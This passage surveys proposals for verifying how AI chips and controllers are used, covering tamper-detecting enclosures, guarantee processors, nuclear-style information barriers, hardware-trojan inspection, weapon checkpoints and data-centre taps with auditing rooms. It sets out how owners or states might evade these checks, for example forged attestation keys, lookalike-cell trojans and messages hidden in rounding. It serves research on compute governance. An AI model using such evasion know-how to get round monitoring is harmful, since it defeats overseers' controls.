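To test this, the researchers drilled a grid of holes in the lid of a working Dell server and had a robot lower a 1-millimetre-thick metal needle 40 millimetres into the case. They repeated this for 10 days at 117 positions while the server's workload alternated between idle and full. Fans and temperature changes disturbed some frequencies much more than others, so they first recorded 300 readings of the undisturbed server and discarded the 30% of frequencies that varied most.

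| Equipment | Needle positions detected, out of 117 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory network analyser | 114–116 | None |
| Radio chips costing less than $5 each | 90–108 | None |

These results are good for a method that needs only two antennas, but the absence of false alarms is weak evidence that they would be rare in use. The researchers set the alarm threshold after taking the readings, at a level that none of the normal ones exceeded. The test also lasted only ten days, and a system that averaged one false alarm a month would get through ten days without any about 72% of the time.

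The 117 positions were all in the part of the server that the antennas covered well, while about 50 others were mostly in a region the antennas barely covered. The method also works poorly near the walls of the case, so an attacker might reach the underside of the main circuit board unnoticed. More antennas or a different layout could reduce these gaps. The researchers did not test plastic needles with a very thin wire inside, which would disturb the radio waves less.

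*Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) adds a software-controlled surface that changes how radio signals reflect. Tuning the surface made detection more sensitive and more robust, which helps because antenna coverage of a given computer is hard to predict. According to the paper, an attacker might try to evade detection by manipulating the radio signals.

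### A mesh that spins

Götte and Scheuermann propose an inertial HSM, in which a coarse mesh made from ordinary circuit boards spins around a stationary computer. To bypass part of the mesh, an attacker would have to stop it or work on it as it turned. An accelerometer on the mesh measures

a = ω²r

where ω is the speed of rotation and *r* the distance from the axis. At 1,000 revolutions a minute and 10 centimetres from the axis, the acceleration is over 100 times that of gravity. A person could not survive turning with the mesh for long, so the attacker would need a purpose-built robot. Slowing the mesh to half speed would cut the reading to a quarter, which even a cheap sensor would detect.

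The large acceleration also makes false alarms from knocks unlikely. The 2011 Tohoku earthquake shook the ground at about 0.3 times gravity, which is tiny compared with the normal reading. The motor might use 10 watts, so a large laptop battery could keep the mesh turning for about 10 hours in a power cut.

The researchers built a proof of concept with an accelerometer designed for cars and concluded that it already gives a useful level of security. They left off the vertical parts of the mesh when testing whether the accelerometer could detect braking, so those tests don't show how well the design resists a break-in. The prototype is also weak where the shaft passes through the mesh, because the surface there moves slowly, and a product would need extra protection at that point. The design suits a server room better than a robot or vehicle, because a heavy spinning part resists being tilted.

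### What FIPS 140 Level 4 certifies

Buyers who can't test an enclosure themselves usually rely on FIPS 140, the US government's four-level standard for cryptographic modules. A Level 3 module must detect when its covers are opened and then erase its keys. A Level 4 module must be surrounded by protection that detects penetration from any direction, and it must also withstand or respond to abnormal voltage and temperature.

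Staat and colleagues describe two products that illustrate how much the levels differ. The HSM used by Amazon's key management service has Level 3 physical security, with a hard metal case, a removable cover and a switch that triggers erasure. IBM's 4767, a card that plugs into a server, has Level 4, with a mesh around the electronics and voltage and temperature sensors.

Petrie and Aarne counted only four Level 4 devices in April 2025, from two suppliers, IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices, although someone had broken an older IBM model. That record is encouraging but hard to interpret, because manufacturers keep their defences secret and few outsiders have the equipment to attack them. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that they cannot estimate. Reuel and colleagues also found little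 evidence about how well tamper-proofing works in practice.

A Level 4 certificate also covers a much smaller computer than an AI controller. Götte and Scheuermann note that one of the fastest HSMs from Thales, a large manufacturer, produces 20,000 signatures a second, while one laptop processor core produces 36,000. Such a module could guard an attestation key or release a key to approved software, but it could not run a large model or verify whether the unprotected server next to it was running the approved model.

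### An AI chip and a guarantee processor in one enclosure

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting the AI chip itself inside the enclosure, together with its memory and a small guarantee processor that checks how the chip is used. They call the combination a flexHEG. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work, which is a design study rather than a product.

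The guarantee processor's position determines what it can observe.

| Position | What it can observe | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the AI chip | The chip's internal state, and what enters and leaves | Needs the chipmaker's help and a new chip design |
| In the network card | Traffic between servers, and possibly the AI chip's memory | Misses traffic that stays inside the server |
| In the server's management module | Power use, and possibly the AI chip's memory | Off the main data path, so an attacker can more easily feed it false readings |
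| Outside, measuring power | Power use only | Cannot identify the model |

An existing prototype measures power at high resolution. Petrie and Aarne prefer what they call an interlock, where all data and instructions for the AI chip must pass through a component that the guarantee processor controls. The processor could then block activity as well as observe it, for example by not passing on an unapproved model or by stopping a training run that exceeded an agreed amount of computing. It could also limit which chips work together by encrypting everything that leaves the enclosure and giving the key only to approved chips.

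In the inspected machine, the guarantee processor could hash the weights on their way to the AI chip and sign each answer before it leaves the machine. The owner would have to breach the enclosure to run another model on that chip or forge the processor's signature, but could still serve users from a different machine without doing so.

The guarantee processor could also redo some of the AI chip's work. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip. At that speed it could recheck about 0.5% of the calculations, which is enough to expose widespread falsification but would seldom catch a single false result.

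Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's traffic with other GPUs would take computation equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity, and encrypting all its memory traffic would take about 11%. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption instead. Memory inside the enclosure may not need encryption.

Everyone who relies on the guarantee processor has to trust it. It can be much simpler than an AI chip, so its makers could publish the full design and let outsiders compare it with scans of randomly chosen units. Another option is to fit three processors from different manufacturers and act only when two agree.

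### Updates that the owner cannot refuse

In the flexHEG design, the guarantee processor would require regular updates, for example every three months, and would block the AI chip if none arrived. It would accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance had signed it. Those parties could be the owner alone, the owner and a regulator, or a group of governments. Different kinds of update could need different signatures, and an update could change the rules for later ones.

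The deadline depends on a clock that the owner cannot stop or turn back, so the clock also needs protection and a battery. Because updates are compulsory, working machines would stop at the deadline if the signers quarrelled or lost their keys. A thief with enough of the signers' keys could also change the rules on every machine at once without opening any of them.

### What tampering triggers

If the sensors detect an intrusion, the tamper circuit erases the secrets on both the AI chip and the guarantee processor, including the key that signs reports. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it over the network. Each device could also send a frequent "all OK" signal, and an inspector would investigate any device that stopped sending it.

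For checking a controller, erasing the keys is enough, because the opened machine can no longer pass as the approved one. But the owner still has a working AI chip, now free of any restrictions. If the aim is to limit what the owner can do with the chip in future, the enclosure has to disable the chip too. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

- Charged capacitors could release a damaging voltage into the chip. Engineers could add these to existing products.
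- Thousands of tiny one-time switches inside the chip could change state permanently, so that it no longer works. The chipmaker would have to design them in.
- A small amount of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy part of the chip. This is the most experimental option.

### Heat and repair

Removing heat is the most obvious engineering problem. Götte and Scheuermann consider a mesh embedded in a layer of resin 5 centimetres square and 5 millimetres thick. Heat passes through it so slowly that each watt raises the chip's temperature by 2 degrees. A chip allowed to get 60 degrees hotter than the air can therefore use only 30 watts, compared with about 600 under an ordinary cooler. Nvidia's B200 uses up to 1,200 watts, so it can't run under a conventional HSM cover.

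The coolant therefore has to cross the boundary. Air could enter through a metal foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, while radio sensing checks that nobody has disturbed the foam. In a liquid-cooled server, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a separate loop outside. Götte and Scheuermann's spinning mesh has gaps for air because it only has to sweep past each point once per turn. Designers could instead put a very thin protective layer between the chip and its cooler, but it would have to conduct heat extremely well.

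Large enclosures are easier to cool and to fit around existing equipment, but they need to be opened more often. If each AI chip has a 5% chance of needing repair in a year, an enclosure with eight chips has a 34% chance of needing to be opened that year, and a rack with 72 has a 97% chance. Spare chips inside the enclosure could take over from broken ones, as spare memory does in a solid-state drive. This is simpler when all the chips connect through central switches than when each connects to its neighbours, as in Google's designs.

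Technicians will still have to open some enclosures for repairs. They can open and close a spinning mesh or a case with radio sensing, but they have to destroy a resin-covered foil to get in. Götte and Scheuermann suggest giving a trusted technician a signed digital token to switch off one particular machine within a set period, with independent witnesses present if necessary. The machine could transfer its secrets to a running spare before it is switched off. As with seals, an inspector would have to watch the repair.

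### False alarms, cost and scale

A false alarm does far more harm here than with a sensor that only sends a message. If a company runs 100,000 AI chips, each in its own enclosure, and each enclosure gives a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average, the company will have about 100 false alarms a year. If an alarm only erases keys, an inspector has to examine and re-enrol those 100 machines. If it destroys the chip, and each chip costs $30,000, the company loses $3 million of working hardware a year. Destroying chips therefore makes sense only if false alarms are extremely rare or if an unrestricted chip is very dangerous.

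Petrie and Aarne suggest that buyers might accept paying roughly 1 to 2% extra for a flexHEG in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% if senior leaders strongly support it. They do not estimate its actual price. At $30,000 a chip, 1 to 2% is only $300 to $600 for the enclosure, sensors, battery and guarantee processor together.

The number of chips also affects how strong each enclosure has to be. If defeating one enclosure costs $1 million, secretly freeing 10,000 chips would cost a company up to $10 billion, though the price would probably fall with practice. Altering a single inspected controller would cost its owner only $1 million. An enclosure strong enough for the chips in a data centre may therefore be too weak for one important machine.

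Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that chipmakers would need one to four years to add the hardware to their designs, and that the new chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier of AI. Work begun in April 2025 would therefore finish between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Only equipment that engineers can add to existing servers could have met the 2027 date, but an attacker can more easily separate it from the chip it is supposed to control.

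## Verification between rival states

An enclave, a seal or a key-erasing enclosure helps a verifier only if the verifier trusts whoever made it, and two rival governments may have no maker they both trust. If the inspecting state brings its own monitoring device, the state that owns the machine may fear that the device will copy the model's weights or military secrets. If the owner supplies the device, the inspecting state may fear that it will report that the approved controller is running even when it isn't.

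A chipmaker's signature does not prove that a measurement came from a genuine chip. A company that holds the root key could generate a key pair on an ordinary computer, certify it as belonging to a genuine chip, and sign any measurement with it. Every signature would verify, and nobody would have to open a case or fit an interposer. A government could secretly order a company in its territory to do this. An American inspector therefore has little reason to accept reports from Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre. If the chips are American, the Chinese owner has to worry about hidden functions that leak data.

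Baker and colleagues suggest it may be feasible to transfer the authority to approve a chip's system software from its vendor to a verifier. The vendor could then no longer approve false firmware, but it would still have designed the circuits and might have kept a copy of the chip's secrets.

A state that has joined an agreement usually wants any cheating to stay secret, which helps the verifier. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), builds on this assumption. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. If that loss is ten times the expected gain, a detection chance a little above 10% is enough. But the state can rehearse its attack on copies of the equipment and use it only once it works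 reliably.

### Information barriers in nuclear verification

Nuclear weapons experts have worked on verification between rival states since the late 1980s. A treaty might require inspectors to confirm that an object is a real warhead before its owner dismantles it. A radiation detector could confirm this, but the full measurement would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. An information barrier is a device that takes and analyses the measurement but shows the inspector only "pass" or "fail".

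*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) explains that the host must be sure the measuring device leaks nothing, even if it breaks down, while the inspector must be sure it has no hidden switch that lets the host force a "pass". These needs conflict after the measurement, when the inspector would like to take the device away and open it, but the host objects because the device has held secret data.

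Designers aimed for simple devices but kept adding parts. One American system, built for a joint project with Russia and the IAEA, used four computers to collect data and a fifth to combine the results. Its successor ran Windows XP. In 2007, Britain and Norway started the first joint project between a state with nuclear weapons and one without, and published their software and circuit diagrams so that anyone could inspect them. Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) lists even this project among those that suffered from complexity. It quotes Glaser's complaint that people add features until "no one really understands" the device completely.

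Kütt and Glaser chose the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, and built their prototype around an Apple IIe home computer. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor, which leaves little room for a backdoor. Its makers also designed it before anyone had planned the warhead inspections, so they had no reason to sabotage them. Enthusiasts have since photographed the chip and rebuilt its circuit transistor by transistor.

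The prototype records 262,144 gamma rays and sorts them by energy into 12 bins. It then compares the counts with a template, a stored measurement of an object that both sides accept as genuine:

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Mᵢ is the count in bin *i* for the inspected object, and Tᵢ is the count in the template. A low total means a close match, and the researchers set the pass limit at 100. They used radioactive cobalt as the genuine object and added a little caesium to make a false one. They measured each object 150 times, and the totals for the two were clearly distinct. Each measurement took two to three minutes.

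The tests used laboratory sources, not warheads. Someone also has to confirm that the chip is a real 6502 and not a modern imitation, and Kütt and Glaser planned to try X-ray microscopy for this. For AI, the larger difficulty is speed. The 6502 runs at about a million cycles a second, so even at one byte per cycle, reading 140 gigabytes of weights would take 39 hours. It could compare two hashes, but another machine would have to compute them.

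By 2019, after almost 30 years of work, no information barrier had satisfied both a host and an inspector. Nuclear verification has worked much better where inspectors did not depend on shared electronics. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that the strongest systems for verifying non-proliferation, limits on American and Russian weapons, and test bans have had no known major failures. These systems relied mostly on declarations, site visits, simple measurements, satellites and remote sensors. Earlier, weaker systems failed. The IAEA used to concentrate on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

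Baker concludes that AI treaties could become about as verifiable as nuclear ones if engineers develop secure, affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets. That condition is hard to meet because it closely resembles the problem that defeated the information barriers. Inspectors can count missiles by sight, but they can't tell which model a server holds by looking at it.

### Searching chips for hardware trojans

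States that distrust a chip's manufacturer could examine its circuits for hardware trojans, malicious changes hidden in the chip. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Kison and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works on four real chips from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing generations.

A chip's logic is built from small standard circuits called cells, each of which performs a simple operation. One team of researchers introduced ten differences between each chip and its design file: four extra cells where the design had only filler, and six cells swapped for others. A second team ground and etched away the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare the images with the design.

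| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Extra cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Time to take the images | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

Puschner and colleagues found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, with few enough false alarms to check by hand. However, they examined only about one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. At the same speed, one microscope would need more than three years to cover 800 square millimetres, roughly the size of the largest AI chips, which also have much finer features.

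The inspection destroys the chip, so inspectors can only use it on a sample. As with sealed controllers, a random sample would probably expose widespread tampering but miss a single altered chip.

The researchers also chose their swaps at random, whereas a skilled attacker would look for cells that resemble each other. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, searched the same images for such pairs. They found that cells with opposite functions often look alike, such as XOR, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ, and XNOR, which outputs 1 when they match. Their method could not tell apart the cells in five pairs on the 28 nm chip and in one pair on each of the 90 and 40 nm chips. The 65 nm chip had no identical pairs but several close ones.

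To show what an attacker could do with these pairs, Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Two swaps in the 28 nm version gave every program the highest privilege level, which would let it read secret keys or interfere with secure boot. They simulated the design but did not manufacture it.

Better microscopes would help only partly, because the cells themselves look more alike on the 28 nm chip. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to grow as chips shrink, though their evidence for this comes from a single 28 nm design library. Designers of any chip that rivals will inspect should leave out cell types that look alike. Leaving out the nine cell types in the 28 nm lookalike pairs increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would then look different from the cell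 it replaced.

Both studies assume that the original design contains nothing malicious and that the attacker works in the factory or along the delivery route. If the chip's designer cooperates with a rival government, the chip can match its design and still have a backdoor. Inspectors would then have to obtain and understand the whole design, which commercial chipmakers keep secret. An attacker in the factory could also change the chemical treatment of the silicon without altering the visible layout.

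Designing chip layouts that resist trojans has also proved difficult. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams with 23 designers tried to protect 7 nm layouts against three attackers. Even highly optimised layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses. Microscopy is therefore useful for checking a small chip with a published design, but it gives a state little reason to trust a rival's AI accelerator.

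### Sealed records of human control

Secrecy is especially important for controllers in weapons. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) considers a treaty that bans weapons from choosing and attacking targets on their own but still allows remote control. The difference between an autonomous weapon and a remote-controlled one may be a single software setting. Gubrud and Altmann consider it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option, so they propose collecting evidence that a person ordered each attack.

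The operator's console would record the images and data shown to the operator, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands given, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record, R. Beside the console would be a "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are public. When the operator orders an attack, the glass box stores

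U = (t, H(R))

where *t* is the time and H(R) is the hash of the record. Gubrud and Altmann call U a use-of-force identifier. The console's glass box sends it to a second one on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fires. Inspectors visit from time to time to collect the identifiers and check the boxes. They learn when each attack took place but nothing about its content.

Suppose another state later claims that a drone fired on its own at 14:05:10, and the drone's glass box contains an identifier with the time 14:05:07. The drone's owner can show investigators all or part of the record, and they can check that its hash matches. If the drone fired before the identifier's time, or has no identifier for the attack, a command from that console did not cause it to fire.

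The hash shows that nobody changed the record afterwards, but not that the record gave a true account of what happened. A state could film an operator at the controls while software chose the target and issued the command. A real operator could also approve every suggestion without checking it. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to judge each target without relying on the machine's assessment, but a hash cannot show whether they did. A state might also claim to have lost an embarrassing record, so the treaty would need a rule for lost records.

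The scheme was only a sketch, and it covers only registered weapons. Its main strength is that the shared hardware can be simple. The glass box needs a clock, some storage and a processor that can hash a short recording, so both sides could examine it far more easily than the weapon's own computer.

### Verification zones and checkpoints

Mittelsteadt would instead have inspectors examine how the weapon's parts are connected. The owner divides the weapon into verification zones, which inspectors may examine, and quarantine zones, which stay secret. Inspectors assume that every quarantine zone contains AI and try to verify that none can control a critical function such as firing. Any instructions between the two kinds of zone pass through a checkpoint, a small piece of software that accepts only permitted messages from permitted sources.

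For a drone that may fire only on a human's order, for example, the owner opens to inspection the weapon-release system, the checkpoint in front of it and the receiver for the operator's commands. The navigation, target-recognition and fuel systems stay closed.

| Message to the weapon-release system | Source | Checkpoint's response |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Operator, through the inspected receiver | Accepts |
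| Fire | Target-recognition software | Blocks |
| Target coordinates | Navigation software | Accepts |
| Fire | Fuel system, which has no reason to send this | Blocks |

The inspectors read the checkpoint's code, which can be short, and trace the wiring to check that no other route leads to the weapon. They then hash the code in the verification zones. At later visits they hash it again, and a match shows that the owner has not changed it. They can keep the hash without a copy of the code, and the owner can update the navigation software without causing a mismatch. Hashing the code repeatedly between visits would make it risky to install other software for a single mission, but this would require a device that nobody had built when Mittelsteadt proposed it in 2021.

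Secrecy remains an obstacle even with this limited access. Mittelsteadt expects states to refuse inspection of a weapon's operating system and would leave it in a quarantine zone. But if the checkpoint runs under that operating system, the system could alter the checkpoint or send a firing command around it. The checkpoint should therefore have its own processor and the only connection to the weapon. Letting a rival inspect part of a weapon also helps the rival find flaws to attack, a risk that Mittelsteadt accepts.

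Most existing weapons would need to be redesigned, because their systems are too interconnected to divide neatly, and sending every instruction through one point may slow them down. Mittelsteadt replies that arms control has required slow and expensive changes before, such as the destruction of American chemical weapons. That reply is fair for new weapons, but it doesn't help much with the thousands already in service.

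Inspectors could look for AI chips instead of reading code. If the weapon-release system has no AI chips and no connection to a system that has them, AI probably does not control it. Mittelsteadt cited a 2021 forecast that specialised chips would make up 70% of the chips in AI systems within five years. But ordinary processors can also run AI models, and a small drone may need nothing faster. Mittelsteadt therefore recommends this inspection only as a first pass.

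The AI could also be at the ground station. A checkpoint on the drone would accept a correctly signed order to fire whether a person or a program sent it. Gubrud and Altmann's record of the console covers part of this gap, so a treaty would do better to use both the checkpoint and the record.

### Six layers for data centres

Baker and colleagues consider agreements on the largest AI projects, those that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A verifier would have to establish that the owner did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no hidden data centres exist. An owner could cheat through a gap in any one of these checks, so the weakest check largely determines the strength of the whole system.

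The proposal has six layers, each intended to cover all four points on its own.

| Layer | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Rivals may not trust the supplier |
| Network taps | Data exchanged between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings, compared with the declared work | Needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
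| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistent answers | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Several mediocre layers of verification can add up to a strong system. If each of six layers had a 40% chance of detecting a violation, and the layers were independent, the chance of at least one detecting it would be 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%. In practice the layers would not be fully independent. A state that can frighten its engineers into silence weakens both the interviews and the whistleblower programme, and a flaw in the computers that analyse the evidence could affect both the taps and the sensors.

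The layers that depend on people could start soonest because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect owners to be able to evade the technical layers until engineers have made substantial progress. Ansari gives the example of software that identifies AI training from power use and network traffic. It has reached 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work.

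### A system without a shared chip

Cankaya focuses on one technical system that engineers could add to existing data centres. Baker and colleagues keep security features in AI chips as one possible layer, but Cankaya advises the field to give low priority to complex chips that both rivals could trust. The system may use seals, physical unclonable functions and signing keys, but never as the only defence against tampering. Guards, cameras and inspections provide the main physical protection.

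It works as follows:

1. A tap on the cables in and out of a group of AI chips hashes all the traffic. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the traffic itself.
2. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The owner has to produce the matching data.
3. The data goes to a sealed-off auditing room inside the data centre. It contains at least three small groups of computers: one that the owner trusts, one that the verifier trusts, and one that a third party trusts.
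4. Each group repeats the declared calculation, compares the result with the recorded output, and checks it against the rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list.
5. A result leaves the room only if all the groups agree.

If the verifier's computers were set up to send out the model's weights, their output would differ from that of the owner's computers, and nothing would be released. If the owner's computers reported a false "pass", that result would not match the one from the verifier's computers. Each side therefore needs to trust only its own equipment.

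The taps use the same principle. An optical splitter, made by fusing glass fibres together, sends one copy of a tap's output to the verifier and another to the owner. The owner recomputes the hashes and would notice any extra data. Both sides can inspect the glass under a microscope, which is far easier than inspecting a processor. The owner's equipment retransmits each signal to stop the tap from hiding a message in its timing or brightness. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the content is unchanged.

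The verifier could still extract a little information by programming its computers to disagree, because each blocked result would reveal one bit, a yes or a no. The two sides would have to agree on how many blocked results to tolerate before they investigate.

### Repeating the calculation exactly

Repeating a large model's work takes fast AI chips, which are too complicated for either side to trust fully. Cankaya proposes putting a small, simple computer in charge of each AI chip. The simple computer gives the chip the inputs but withholds the output that the owner declared, so a compromised chip could not just copy it. The simple computer then compares the two outputs itself.

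The result of a repeated computation should match the original to the last bit. Otherwise the computers might disagree, and an owner could hide messages in whatever variation the verifier tolerated. An exact match is hard to get, as in spot checks of a GPU's work, because rounding depends on the order of addition. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because each small number is rounded away as it is added. But 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.01.

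The owner therefore has to record everything that affects this order: the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number. With this information, a different kind of computer can imitate the original arithmetic. Cankaya has demonstrated this with Qwen3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights, but has not yet made the software efficient.

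Because the verifier chooses its samples at random, the number of checks it needs depends on the level of cheating it wants to detect, not on the size of the data centre. If 1% of the declared calculations are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% are false, the verifier needs 3,000 checks for the same chance. Random checks are therefore suited to finding a secret training run, which would take up a noticeable share of a data centre's work, but not a single forbidden request.

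Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the auditing room unnecessary, because they let an owner show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, a single GPU took 803 seconds to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, 300 proofs would take 67 hours, which is tolerable for occasional checks. But these proofs work with whole numbers and do not yet reproduce a GPU's rounding.

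### What access the verifier needs

Under this system, inspectors do not need to look inside processors, but they do need extensive access to the building. They must confirm that every cable leaving the monitored area passes through a tap, and then monitor the cabling. They must also monitor the outer perimeter, who enters, and which equipment each visitor touches. The verifier's sensors check for radio or sound signals that might carry data past the taps, and filters block signals on the power lines. From time to time, inspectors remove randomly chosen optical parts and take them to a laboratory.

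Cankaya aims to keep hidden traffic from the AI chips below about a thousand bits per second, which is much easier than eliminating it and should make large-scale secret work impractical. The auditing room needs stricter protection, because the verifier's own computers handle the owner's weights there and even a few leaked bits could matter. Its equipment might fill only three racks, which would make the room easier to guard than the whole data centre.

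A government may refuse to have a rival's inspectors and sensors in its most valuable data centres. Baker's history suggests that it might still agree, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were and accepted inspections. However, the arrangement, like certificates of location, would not suit a drone or a warehouse vehicle. A tap also cannot reveal a data centre that the owner has not declared, so the verifier would have to rely on satellites, informants and spies to find it.

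A hash mismatch between rivals is also dangerous in itself, because the hash would not show whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Treating every mismatch as a violation would soon collapse the agreement, while excusing every one would let the owner pass off cheating as a malfunction. Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which errors are common, then agreeing on steps that reveal more data until the cause is clear. The working paper does not settle what those steps would be.

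### What engineers have built

By December 2026, engineers had built or tested many of the parts, but apparently not a complete system designed to withstand a hostile government.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps, used by stock exchanges and defence networks | A hardened version whose processors check each other |
| Filters for hidden messages in network traffic | A university prototype on a programmable switch | A version with fixed circuits that rivals could examine |
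| Exact repetition of AI calculations | Demonstration on a model with 4 billion weights | Efficient software |
| Auditing room | Older prototypes of related devices | A working room with computers from rival states |
| Checks that a server's memory holds no undeclared data | Early experiments | Proof that a check can distinguish one server's memory from another's |
| AI programs that inspect records | A demonstration that classified work as training or ordinary use | Resistance to deliberate deception |
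| Shielding against hidden signals | Expensive secure rooms and filters | Versions that factories can produce in large numbers |

A network tap used for arms control has to withstand tampering by an owner with a government's resources, whereas existing taps serve owners who want their traffic copied. Only realistic attacks on a finished system can show whether a tap meets this requirement.

No government appears to have adopted any of these proposals for weapons or data centres. In April 2026 Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on companies' own figures for the computing power used in training, and that none had an independent technical way to check them. Government institutes have taken part in enclave trials. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy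 software. The participants were cooperating, so the tests give little evidence of how the technology would perform between rivals.

Baker recommends starting with a limited verification system that states can expand quickly if they later decide to. The strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones. For AI, states might first install taps and an auditing room in one data centre that holds no military secrets, and invite experts from both sides to try to defeat them.
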